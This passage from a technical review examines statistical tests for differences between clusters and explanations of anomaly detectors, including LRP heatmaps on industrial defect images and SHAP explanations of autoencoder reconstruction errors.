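where $D$ is the distance that noise alone would produce between two groups fixed in advance.

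In the bell-curve example, $d$ is 1.60. If the noise is known to have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.2, so the observed distance is 8 standard errors and an ordinary test gives a p-value of about $10^{-15}$. Suppose the points nearest the cut are at −0.02 and 0.02. Sliding the clusters together by more than 0.04 in total pushes these points across the cut, so $S$ contains only distances above 1.56. Such distances are extremely unlikely, but about 20% of them are also above 1.60. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.20, which is no evidence of two groups.

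Two real groups of 50 points, centred at −2.5 and 2.5 with no point within 0.25 of the cut, give a very different result. The observed distance is 5, $S$ starts at 4.5, and the p-value is about $10^{-26}$. In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) interpret their own version of the test in this way, as a measure of how far two clusters can move towards each other while remaining separate.

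Gao and colleagues applied their test to the gene activity of 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell. Hierarchical clustering divided the cells into three clusters. The ordinary test gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters, while theirs gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells of each of three types, their test gave p-values below $10^{-27}$ for every pair.

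The correction can also miss real differences. On penguin measurements, it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly different on a plot. The observed distances were close to the lower limit of $S$, where the test has little power. A large corrected p-value therefore doesn't prove there is only one group.

Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the test to k-means. Many sequences of intermediate assignments can lead to the same final clusters, so they consider only datasets on which k-means goes through the same sequence as on the observed data. This makes the calculation practical but the test somewhat less powerful.

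### Testing one feature at a time

These tests compare all features at once, but an attribution describes individual features. The closest statistical counterpart to an attribution is the test for hierarchical clustering and k-means in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023). This test shifts the two clusters in the chosen feature, moves correlated features along with that feature, and again keeps only the shifts that leave the clustering unchanged.

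In their simulations, only the first and last of 10 features had different means in the true groups. Ordinary p-values for the other features were much too small, and even smaller when the features were strongly correlated. The corrected p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no real difference. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) found that the ordinary method's 90% confidence intervals for a difference in one feature contained the true value only 37% of the time when the data had no groups. The equivalent test would give a false positive 63% of the time instead of 10%. When the groups were strongly separated, the intervals contained the true value 91% of the time, because the algorithm then finds nearly the same clusters whatever the noise.

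Chen and Gao also clustered 833 T cells of one type into four groups and tested 500 genes. They allowed an expected 20% of the reported differences to be false. The ordinary test flagged more than 60% of the genes, and the corrected test flagged almost none. On a mixture of four real cell types, both tests flagged similar numbers of genes.

This test and an attribution can disagree without either being wrong. In the bell-curve example, the first feature receives all the attribution because k-means used it, but the corrected test finds no difference between the clusters' means on that feature beyond what the clustering itself would produce. The reverse can happen when a surrogate uses only one of two duplicated features. The other receives no attribution, although it differs just as much between the clusters.

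### What counts as noise

The single-feature test assumes that data points are independent and that each is a true mean plus normally distributed noise. It also assumes that the analyst knows the covariance of the noise, meaning how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

"Noise" here has to include ordinary variation within a group. Suppose the 100 values are people's heights, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst counted only the tiny measurement error as noise, the test would correctly find a difference between the two clusters, because the taller half really is taller. But that wouldn't mean height comes in two types. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) gives a related warning that a valid comparison of selected clusters is not automatically evidence about underlying populations.

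Estimating the noise from the clustered data is also risky. The spread within the two halves of the bell curve is 0.60 rather than 1, because the cut removed part of the variation. Using 0.60 in the corrected test lowers the p-value from 0.20 to 0.013, so the test again produces a false discovery. Using the spread of the whole dataset avoids this, but if there are real groups, that spread includes the distance between them and makes them harder to detect. Gao and colleagues prove that an overestimate is safe in large samples. For the T cells, they estimated the covariance from more than 9,000 cells left out of the clustering.

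A newer test by Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, needs no estimate. It rearranges the points in the two clusters at random while preserving their overall mean and covariance, and keeps only the arrangements from which the algorithm recovers the same clusters. The p-value is essentially the share of these in which the clusters look at least as separate as in the real data. In simulations without real groups, the tests gave these false positive rates at a nominal level of 5%:

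| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 85–100% |
| Corrected k-means test, covariance estimated within clusters | 16.1% |
| Data thinning, covariance estimated from the whole sample | about 2% |
| New test | 5.7% |

The 16.1% and 5.7% come from one simulation setting, and the other two rows come from a broader study. In another simulation, with well-separated groups, the new test detected 99% of the real differences. The corrected k-means test detected 78% when it used the true covariance and 18% when it used the covariance of the whole sample.

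Chen and Gao then tried the new test on drug reviews, which they had converted to numbers with a language model. K-means split 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two clusters. The ordinary p-value was about $10^{-13}$ and the new one was 0.14. Among 300 reviews of drugs for three conditions, the new test found a difference between every pair of clusters.

The new test works with any deterministic clustering algorithm, including graph-based methods that are popular in biology. But it compares all features together, so it can't identify which one differs. It also tests a stricter hypothesis, that all the points in both clusters have the same true mean. With heavy-tailed data, it remained accurate after k-means but gave too many false positives after one form of hierarchical clustering.

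Other recent work adapts the correction to particular algorithms. *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) covers spectral clustering, which earlier exact tests could not handle, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) covers k-means on the activations of certain neural networks. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to hierarchical clustering to obtain a valid p-value for each merge.

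### Splitting every value in two

Data thinning splits each value into two parts instead of dividing the points into two sets. For normal data with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, an even split adds random noise $\zeta$ with standard deviation $\sigma/2$ to half of the value and subtracts it from the other half:

$$x^{(1)}=\tfrac12x+\zeta,\qquad x^{(2)}=\tfrac12x-\zeta.$$

Thinning uses random noise to split each data point into two independent parts. The analyst clusters the first parts, then applies an ordinary test to the second parts. Every point appears in both sets, so the cluster labels carry over without assigning new points. Thinning works with any clustering algorithm, but each step has only half the information, and two analysts may get different clusters because the noise is random.

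The two parts are independent only if the analyst uses the right value of $\sigma$. If the analyst uses 0.60 for the bell curve when the true value is 1, the two parts have a correlation of about 0.47, and the t-test on the second parts gives a t-statistic of about 4 even though only one group exists.

Neufeld and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They divided 1,000 monocytes, another single type of immune cell, into two clusters and tested 1,000 genes. Thinning improved on the ordinary test but still gave p-values that were too small, probably because the gene counts did not follow the assumed distributions. Chen and Gao's single-feature test came reasonably close to the correct distribution, but its results were sensitive to the random starting point of k-means, and it performed much worse after small changes in how Neufeld and colleagues selected the cells and genes.

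### Stability and outside outcomes

A stability check, like the resampling in the dietary study, measures how much the clusters change when the data change slightly. It makes no assumption about the noise and can expose clusters that depend on a few points. But stable clusters need not be real groups. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means with two clusters reliably cuts the rectangle across the middle.

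The bell curve behaves similarly. If k-means runs on two separate samples of 100 values, the cuts agree on roughly 93% of new points. With 10,000 values in each sample, they agree on about 99%. Stability increases with the amount of data even though there is only one group. Choosing the number of clusters by stability can also give the wrong number. In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020), all the resampling methods tested on data from two elongated groups selected four clusters, and k-means had cut through the middle of both groups.

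Another check is to test whether the clusters differ in some outcome, such as whether patients later fell ill. An ordinary test is valid here if the clustering didn't use the outcome. A positive result shows that the clusters carry useful information, but splitting a single group can produce the same result. If the outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with the feature in the bell-curve example, its average differs between the two clusters by about 0.8 standard deviations. A more informative check is whether the cluster labels improve a prediction that already uses the original features. Bi and colleagues add that clusters may be irrelevant to an outcome, so a negative result doesn't rule out real groups.

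Their review also describes ClusterDE, a method that creates artificial data with a single group and runs the entire analysis on it for comparison. The same approach could work for a classifier explained with SHAP. If the artificial data produce equally high accuracy and an equally clear leading feature, neither result is evidence of real groups. However, the comparison is reliable only if the artificial data otherwise resemble the real data. If the real measurements are skewed and the artificial ones are symmetrical, the two analyses may differ for that reason alone.

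## Defect detectors for product photographs explained with LRP

A defect in a product photograph is easier to verify than a cluster because it is usually visible. Someone can mark the stained or broken area, and researchers can compare the marked pixels with an explanation of why the detector flagged the photograph. A group in Berlin did this after extending LRP to several anomaly detectors. Some of the detectors separated defective products from good ones accurately even though much of their anomaly score came from harmless details such as wood grain.

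### Scoring an image by its distance from normal ones

A kernel density estimator places a small bump of probability around every training image $u_j$ and adds the bumps up. With $n$ training images, all of normal products, the density at a new image $x$ is proportional to the average of $\exp(-\lambda\|x-u_j\|^2)$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the bumps narrower. The negative logarithm of this average, divided by $\lambda$, is an anomaly score:

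$$o(x)=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-\lambda\|x-u_j\|^2)\Big).$$

The anomaly score is the soft minimum from kernel k-means, applied to the squared distances between the new image and the training images. It is equivalent to a two-layer network that first computes the distances and then takes their soft minimum. The score is high only if the new image is far from every training image.

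Two other detectors have the same form. A one-class support vector machine with Gaussian bumps replaces the equal weights $1/n$ with learned weights $\alpha_j$. Images with zero weight have no effect, and the rest are the support vectors. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula directly as a nearest-neighbour detector called D2Neighbors. With squared distances, D2Neighbors ranks images exactly as a density estimator with the same $\lambda$ does.

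In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) derived the two-layer network for one-class support vector machines. They argue that an image is anomalous only if no training image resembles it, so the second layer should take a minimum. They use the logarithm because the density itself levels off at zero far from the data, while an anomaly score should keep growing as an image becomes stranger.

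### Dividing the score among training images and pixels

The LRP rules for passing the score back come from deep Taylor decomposition, which *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus one term for each input, which is the slope at that point times the change in that input. If the function is zero at the reference point, called a root point, these terms divide the output among the inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition does this one layer at a time.

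The inputs to the soft minimum are the squared distances $d_j=\|x-u_j\|^2$. Lowering all of them by the same amount lowers the soft minimum by that amount, so subtracting the score from every distance gives a root point. The slope for each distance is its share of the sum of exponentials, $\sum_l\exp(-\lambda d_l)$. Training image $j$ receives that share of the score as its relevance $R_j$, as under the min-take-most rule in the k-means network. Each squared distance is already a sum over pixels, so the second step divides $R_j$ in proportion to the squared differences:

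$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_i-u_{ij})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}\,R_j.$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (4, 4), and the two training images are (1, 3) and (2, 0). With $\lambda$ = 1/10, the score is 13.80, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Training image | Squared distance | Relevance | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10.09 | 9.08 | 1.01 |
| (2, 0) | 4 + 16 = 20 | 3.71 | 0.74 | 2.97 |
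| Total | | 13.80 | 9.82 | 3.98 |

The first pixel receives most of the score because it differs most from the closer training image. Kauffmann, Montavon and colleagues (2018) applied the method to geological data from the oil industry in *Unsupervised Detection and Explanation of Latent-class Contextual Anomalies*. They similarly describe a feature as relevant if it differs from a training point more than the other features do, that training point is among the nearest, and the new point is anomalous overall.

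Part of the score does not come from pixel differences. A new image identical to the training image (1, 3) would still score 3.80, because the formula averages over both training images and the other one is further away. The 2018 rule for support vector machines accounts for this by capping the amount each training image passes on at its share times its own squared distance. In the example, the first training image passes on 7.31 instead of 10.09, so 2.78 of the score is not assigned to any pixel. D2Neighbors uses the simpler rule in the table.

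### Three detectors on digits and products

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to compare a density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector. For the autoencoder, LRP gives each pixel its squared reconstruction error. The deep one-class detector passes the image through a neural network (VGG-16 for the product photographs) and uses the squared length of the resulting feature vector as the score. LRP divides this score among the features and then applies its usual rules for neural networks.

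The researchers tested the detectors on two image collections. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur or added stripes. MVTec-AD contains photographs of 15 kinds of industrial products and materials, with the defective pixels marked. They trained the detectors only on normal images but tuned the deep one on a validation set that included some anomalies.

The team measured detection accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one. A detector that guesses scores 50%. They measured the heatmap's agreement with the real anomaly by cosine similarity, which is 100% if the two are proportional and 0% if they don't overlap. Their Clever Hans score is the difference:

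$$\text{Clever Hans score}=\text{detection accuracy}-\text{agreement}.$$

The deep detector was the most accurate on 13 of the 15 MVTec categories. The table shows the three highest Clever Hans scores for each detector on MVTec, with the agreement calculated from the other two columns.

| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Agreement | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
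| Density estimator | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |
| Density estimator | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 8.2 | 66.4 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 23.7 | 64.8 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

On wood, the density estimator was more accurate than the other two detectors. But in an example with small holes in the wood, LRP assigned most of the relevance to the grain. For a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, the autoencoder's heatmap highlighted fine details near the rim. For an open zipper, the deep detector's heatmap mostly showed the edge between the fabric and the white background.

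The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. A detector that only guesses scores 50 if its heatmap misses the defect completely, even though it has no success to explain. The density estimator on zippers comes close to this. Agreement can also be low when the heatmap lies entirely inside the defect. If 100 pixels are defective and the heatmap evenly covers 25 of them, the cosine similarity is only 50%. The high scores for wood, bottles and toothbrushes are more informative, because those detectors were accurate and the example heatmaps for wood and bottles highlight the wrong areas.

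### Why the structure of each detector matters

In supervised learning, a Clever Hans effect usually comes from a misleading pattern in the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) argue that these detectors show the effect because of how they compute their scores, so more training images would not remove it.

For the density estimator, they point to a property of images with thousands of pixels. The distances from a new image to the training images tend to be nearly equal. When $\lambda$ times the differences between the distances is small, the exponentials in the score are almost linear, and the soft minimum is close to the ordinary average:

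$$o(x)\approx\frac1n\sum_j\|x-u_j\|^2=\|x-\bar u\|^2+\frac1n\sum_j\|u_j-\bar u\|^2.$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average training image. The last term is the same for every new image, so the detector ranks images by their distance from the average. The average of many boards has little grain, so ordinary grain adds to every board's score.

The approximation requires wide bumps (a small $\lambda$) as well as similar distances. With squared distances of 10,000 and 10,100, the soft minimum is 10,049 for $\lambda$ = 0.001, almost exactly the average of 10,050. For $\lambda$ = 0.1 it is 10,007, much closer to the smaller distance. D2Neighbors sets $\lambda$ so that the equivalent of about a quarter of the training images share the weight, so its soft minimum is closer to an average than to a true nearest-neighbour distance.

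A detector that measures distance from the average can also treat a blurred image as unusually normal. Suppose normal two-pixel images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). A uniform grey image would then have a distance of zero, although no training image looks like it. The MNIST-C results fit this account: for two kinds of blur, the density estimator's detection accuracy was only 8%, so it gave the blurred digit a lower anomaly score than the clean one in about 92% of comparisons. These results are evidence of a structural weakness, and they don't depend on heatmaps.

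When an image is far from its training data, the autoencoder may reconstruct it as something that resembles no normal image, and the reconstruction error then reflects meaningless differences. For example, on digits reduced to their outlines, the inside of each stroke had turned from white to black, but the heatmap highlighted only the outline. A related problem with the bottle was that the autoencoder could reproduce the contamination more easily than some normal details at the rim. Shapley values can also explain reconstruction errors.

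The deep detector's network discards some information about the image and amplifies other information. This helps a classifier ignore irrelevant variation, but an anomaly can lie in the information that the network discards. On MNIST-C, the deep detector's accuracy was 13.7% for changes in brightness and 17.4% for fog, far below chance. The other two detectors caught every change in brightness.

In their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues tried to reduce these weaknesses by putting the three anomaly scores on a common scale and averaging them. Over all MVTec categories, the combined detector was less accurate than the deep one but had a lower Clever Hans score. They rank it first when they consider both measures, and expect it to generalise better because its heatmaps cover more kinds of features. They did not test this on photographs taken under different conditions.

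### Looking for fine noise

The later study provides such a test for D2Neighbors. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the numbers here are from the 2024 preprint.

Kauffmann and colleagues chose the five MVTec categories on which D2Neighbors had an F1 score above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. They shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and explained the scores by pixel and by frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe fine detail.

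To get from pixels to frequencies, they used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$. Adding the transform and its inverse to the start of the network changes nothing about the output, but it allows LRP to stop at the frequencies. The wave patterns are perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance is also a sum over frequencies:

$$\|x-u_j\|^2=\sum_k\big(v_k^\top(x-u_j)\big)^2.$$

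Each frequency receives relevance in proportion to its term in the squared distance. In the two-pixel example, the new image differs from the closer training image by 3 in one pixel and 1 in the other. The squared distance of 10 splits into 9 and 1 by pixel, or into 8 for the shared change in brightness and 2 for the contrast between the pixels. Over both training images, the shared change receives 11.41 of the score and the contrast 2.39, for the same total of 13.80.

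On the product photographs, D2Neighbors' heatmaps mostly covered the defects, but a noticeable part of the relevance went to the background. Splitting the relevance by frequency showed that the background part came mainly from fine detail, such as wood grain, specks on pills, printed text on capsules and toothbrush bristles. The defects mostly appeared at middle frequencies.

The squared distance sums differences over the whole image, so many small ones can add as much as a defect. Suppose a photograph has 50,000 pixels, and a stain changes 500 of them by 0.5 each. The stain adds 500 × 0.25 = 125 to the squared distance. If noise changes each of the other 49,500 pixels by 0.05, it adds about 124. Adding absolute differences instead would give 250 for the stain and 2,475 for the noise. With fourth powers, the stain would contribute about 100 times as much as the noise.

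### What smoother resizing did

Kauffmann and colleagues tested whether D2Neighbors depended on fine noise by changing how they shrank the test photographs. The original method kept one pixel and discarded its neighbours, which preserves noise. The new method included antialiasing, which smooths the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. A software update in a factory could plausibly make the same change. The team had already used antialiasing in 2018 because resizing artefacts affected their results.

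The new resizing reduced D2Neighbors' average F1 score from 0.92 to 0.80 and raised the share of defects it missed from 4% to 26%, even though it made the images smoother and arguably better. The team then started each detector with a blur layer, which averages over an 11-by-11 block of pixels with the most weight at the centre. They blurred both the training and test images.

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | With blur, original resizing | With blur, smoother resizing |
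|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The three versions of D2Neighbors lose performance in the order that the stain example predicts. The version that uses absolute differences gives widespread noise the most weight and loses 0.19, while squared differences lose 0.12 and fourth powers lose 0.08. This pattern suggests that fine noise caused the drop, rather than some other effect of the new resizing.

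PatchCore is a more advanced detector that compares small patches of an image instead of whole images. It uses a pretrained neural network to describe each patch $k$ by a feature vector $\phi_k(x)$, and it stores the feature vectors of patches from normal images as $u_j$. The anomaly score is

$$o(x)=\max_k\min_j\|\phi_k(x)-u_j\|,$$

the distance between the most unusual patch and its closest match in storage. Small differences across many patches can't add up, because only the worst patch counts. PatchCore still lost 0.07, mostly on toothbrushes, where its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the new resizing thinned out the bent bristles so much that the pretrained network no longer registered them. With the blur layer, the score on toothbrushes was 0.98. Blurring every image seems an odd remedy for details lost to smoothing, but it also blurs the training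 images, so the detector no longer compares smooth images with noisy ones.

The F1 scores make some of these detectors look better than they are, because most of the test photographs show defects. The capsule test set has 109 defective photographs and 23 normal ones, so flagging every photograph would give an F1 score of 0.90. D2Neighbors scored 0.91. In the 2020 study, a density estimator of the same form had a detection accuracy of only 56% on capsules. On pills, D2Neighbors' score of 0.92 is no better than flagging everything. The results for wood are more meaningful, because D2Neighbors' F1 score fell from 0.93, which is above the 0.86 that flagging everything would give, to 0.67, which is below it.

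### Is the detector at fault, or the heatmap?

A heatmap can miss the defect because the detector relies on something else, or because the explanation method divides the detector's score badly among the pixels. The Clever Hans score can't distinguish between these two causes because it compares the heatmap only with the marked defect.

There are theoretical reasons to take the second possibility seriously. Ruff and colleagues note that there may be several ways to rewrite the same detector as a network, and that LRP can give a different explanation for each. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that if the root points may depend on a layer's input, the framework can justify virtually any explanation. The root point for the soft minimum does depend on the input, because it is found by subtracting the score from each distance. So the derivation alone does not show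 that the heatmaps are right.

For distance-based detectors with one training image, though, the squared distance is a sum of separate pixel terms, which are also the Shapley values when that image is the reference. The choice of rule matters only when dividing the score among several training images. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel receives 71% of the score, but it would receive 90% if the whole score were assigned to the nearest training image. Deep detectors pass the relevance through many more layers, so a misplaced heatmap is weaker evidence against them.

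Two tests from 2018 also support the method for one-class support vector machines. In the first, Kauffmann and colleagues trained the detector on pairs of panels, with a particular digit on the left and nothing on the right. They then created anomalies by adding a digit on the right, and in some cases also replacing the digit on the left. The method assigned relevance mainly to the right panel when only that panel had changed, and to both panels when both had changed.

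The other was a deletion test. Overwriting a pixel can make an image more anomalous, so the test instead set the pixel's difference from every training image to zero. On small photographs, removing pixels in the order LRP gave lowered the score faster than the orders from slopes, edge detection or the difference from the nearest training image, although the last came close for some kernels. No real image can match every training image in a pixel where those images differ, so the test shows that LRP divides the formula well, but not how the detector would respond to an altered photograph.

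The resizing experiment shows that D2Neighbors' decisions depended on fine detail, because it changes the photographs and measures the detector's errors without using a heatmap. If the relevance at high frequencies had been an artefact of LRP, removing fine detail should have made little difference, but F1 fell sharply. A control would strengthen the evidence, for example removing frequencies with little relevance and checking that the errors stay the same.

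Still, a detector's score can depend on fine detail that the detector doesn't use to tell defective products from good ones. Suppose the grain adds between 1,200 and 1,300 to the score of every board, stained or not, and a stain adds 125. Normal boards then score at most 1,300 and stained boards at least 1,325, so a threshold of 1,312 separates them perfectly, and a board exceeds it only because of a stain. LRP correctly assigns about 90% of a stained board's score to the grain. If the grain covers 5,000 pixels, the stain covers 500, and each pixel contributes equally, the agreement with the marked stain is only 30%. Even though only stains trigger the alarm, the Clever Hans score is 70, higher than the density estimator's on real wood.

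The mismatch arises because LRP explains why the score is above zero, while the alarm depends on whether the score exceeds the threshold. Subtracting the average heatmap of normal boards would largely solve this, since the grain contributes about as much to that average as to the heatmap of a flagged board.

The same example shows the limits of the resizing experiment. If smoothing reduces the contribution of the grain by 20%, stained boards score between 1,085 and 1,165, and a detector with the old threshold misses all of them. But normal boards now score at most 1,040, so a new threshold would again separate the two groups perfectly. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the missed defects to lower scores on all images, which suggests they kept the threshold fixed. That is realistic, since a factory might not readjust its detector after a software update, but the ranking of the photographs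 may have changed less than the F1 scores suggest. Measuring the area under the ROC curve before and after the change would show whether it did, because this area doesn't depend on a threshold.

Ruff and colleagues provide some evidence about the ranking from the density estimator on wood. For a board with a liquid stain, the relevance lay on the vertical grain. They then changed the distance to blur the images horizontally, which weakens the grain. The area under the ROC curve fell from 94.7% to 87%, while the average agreement between the heatmaps and the defects rose only from 34% to 38%. They conclude that the grain happened to be related to the defects in the test photographs, and that 87% is a more realistic estimate of how well the detector would do elsewhere.

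In the example with the stained boards, weakening the grain would not make the ranking worse, so the drop supports their conclusion. But the blur may also have weakened the defects, some of which are small holes. They say it left the defects intact, but they did not test either version on new boards. In the 2024 study, the 11-by-11 blur raised D2Neighbors' F1 score on wood from 0.93 to 0.95 under the original resizing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that blur removes fine detail in all directions and F1 is a different measure.

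### A similar problem with X-rays

In the 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues also examined PubMedCLIP, a model that turns medical images into numerical representations for other models to use. They used a version of LRP that explains why the model represents two images as similar. In examples of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the similarity came largely from text printed on the images. A COVID-19 classifier built on these representations had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it gave false positives for 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from a collection with many sources. With so few images, the true rate could be quite different. As in the resizing experiment, the error rate doesn't depend on a heatmap, but it isn't enough to establish that the printed text caused the errors.

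## Autoencoder alarms explained with Shapley values

An autoencoder's anomaly score is already a sum of squared errors, one per feature. In the tests on product photographs, LRP gave each pixel its own error as its attribution. Other researchers use Shapley values because the feature with the largest error isn't always the one that caused that error.

### Large errors on healthy features

The obvious way to explain an alarm is to list the features with the largest errors. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) describes software that does this for a large cooling system. When the total error exceeds a threshold, the software picks the signals with the largest individual errors and looks up the affected subsystem in a table.

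A list of each feature's reconstruction error can mislead because the autoencoder computes each reconstructed value from several features. Suppose two sensors always agree in normal data, so $x_1=x_2$, and the autoencoder maps every point to the nearest point on that line. It maps the readings (0, 4) to (2, 2), so both features have a squared error of 4 even if only one sensor is broken. The readings alone can't show which sensor that is, since (0, 0) and (4, 4) would both be normal.

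A healthy feature can even have the larger error. Suppose $x_1$ is normally twice $x_2$, and a fault raises $x_1$ from 0 to 5 while $x_2$ stays at 0. The nearest normal point is (4, 2), so the squared errors are 1 and 4, and the healthy feature, $x_2$, ranks first. Putting both features on the same scale would fix this example but not the general problem. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with equal spread and $x_3=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, all three features have the same spread, but $x_3$ receives half of the total squared error whichever feature is faulty.

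Engineers call this effect smearing. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) discusses it for principal component analysis (PCA), which works like a linear autoencoder. An alternative to raw errors is the reconstruction-based contribution, the most that the score can fall when only one feature changes. If a single sensor fails and the fault is much larger than the normal signal, no healthy sensor can have a larger contribution than the faulty one. Raw errors don't guarantee this. In the example with errors of 1 and 4, both contributions are 5, so the wrong feature at least doesn't rank higher.

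A recent benchmark for time series, *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), suggests that the problem can be severe. It took three detectors that were good at finding anomalies and used their scores for individual features to identify which features were anomalous. All three did little better than random guessing. They did worst on faults that affected 4 to 12 features on average and best on faults that affected about 140.

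### Explaining the reconstructed values

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, start from the list of large errors and add the reasons for each one:

1. Rank the features by error and keep the largest, for example those that make up 80% of the total.
2. For each of these, run KernelSHAP on the reconstructed value to find how much the other features pushed it up or down.
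3. Call a feature contributing if it pushed the reconstruction away from the actual value, and offsetting if it pushed the reconstruction closer.

The paper illustrates the method with a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The patient is 30 and has no other illnesses, but was recently in a car accident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the actual amount is 1 and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age, clean medical record and previous prescription five days earlier all pushed the reconstruction down, so they are contributing features. The accident pushed it up, so it is an offsetting feature and may explain why the prescription is legitimate. A list of reconstruction errors would have shown only the drug amount, the delay before purchase and the doctor's name.

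In the example with two sensors, each reconstructed value is $(x_1+x_2)/2$. With (2, 2) as the reference, the first sensor's reading of 0 lowers the reconstruction of the second by 1, and the second sensor's reading of 4 raises the reconstruction of the first by 1. Each sensor is therefore a contributing feature for the other's error. This explanation correctly describes a mismatch between the two readings, but it does not show which one is wrong.

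The SHAP values divide up the reconstruction, not the error. If a feature is unrelated to the others, the autoencoder may always reconstruct it as its average. An extreme value then causes a large error, but every SHAP value is zero because no feature moved the reconstruction, so only the error itself explains the alarm.

Antwarg and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP directly on the total error. In most cases, the features with the highest SHAP values also had the largest errors. They took this as a good sign for SHAP, but preferred the longer method because it shows how the features are connected.

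### From artificial data to warranty claims

For the first test, Antwarg and colleagues generated a million records with six features, in which $x_5=x_1+x_2$ and $x_6=x_3+x_4$. They then replaced $x_5$ or $x_6$ with a random value in 5,000 records. They built several autoencoders by hand instead of training one, with one for each way of writing the equations, such as $x_1=x_5-x_2$. If $x_5$ had changed, the combined explanation was supposed to contain exactly $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$.

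The method failed on seven of the 5,000 records, each time by missing one feature. Using a larger set of reference records fixed all seven failures. When an autoencoder computes $x_5$ as $x_1+x_2$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is its value in the record minus its average over the reference records. If the two are close, the SHAP value is near zero, which probably explains the failures. In a second version of the experiment, with binary features and a trained autoencoder, every explanation was correct.

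These tests show that the method finds the broken link, but not that it finds the altered feature, because the expected answer would be the same three features if $x_1$ had changed instead of $x_5$.

The second test used real data on credit card fraud and network attacks. Antwarg and colleagues replaced one feature with random noise, retrained the autoencoder and checked how high the noise ranked in the explanations. They compared their method with a version that uses LIME instead of SHAP. The noise ranked significantly lower with SHAP on both datasets and at every setting they tried.

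The third test resembles a deletion test. They replaced the features named by an explanation, either with their averages or with their reconstructed values, and measured the new anomaly score, averaged over 400 anomalies:

| Features replaced | Credit cards, averages | Credit cards, reconstructed values | Network, averages | Network, reconstructed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
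| Largest error only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

SHAP gave the lowest score in three of the four columns, but its advantage on the credit card data was small. It lowered the score by 31%, compared with 28% for randomly chosen features, which did better than LIME. On the network data, averages were poor replacements and raised the score even when SHAP had chosen the features.

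Antwarg and colleagues worked with a large car manufacturer that wanted to find fraud and mistakes in warranty claims. They trained an autoencoder on 15,000 claims with 1,000 features each, and gave the company's experts the 114 most anomalous claims with explanations. In over 85% of these claims, the first one to three features in the explanation showed why the claim was unusual. Four experts said in interviews that the explanations showed them where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with common ones. The experts liked the method, but nobody reviewed the claims without explanations, so the study doesn't show whether it made them faster or more accurate.

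### What should replace an absent feature?

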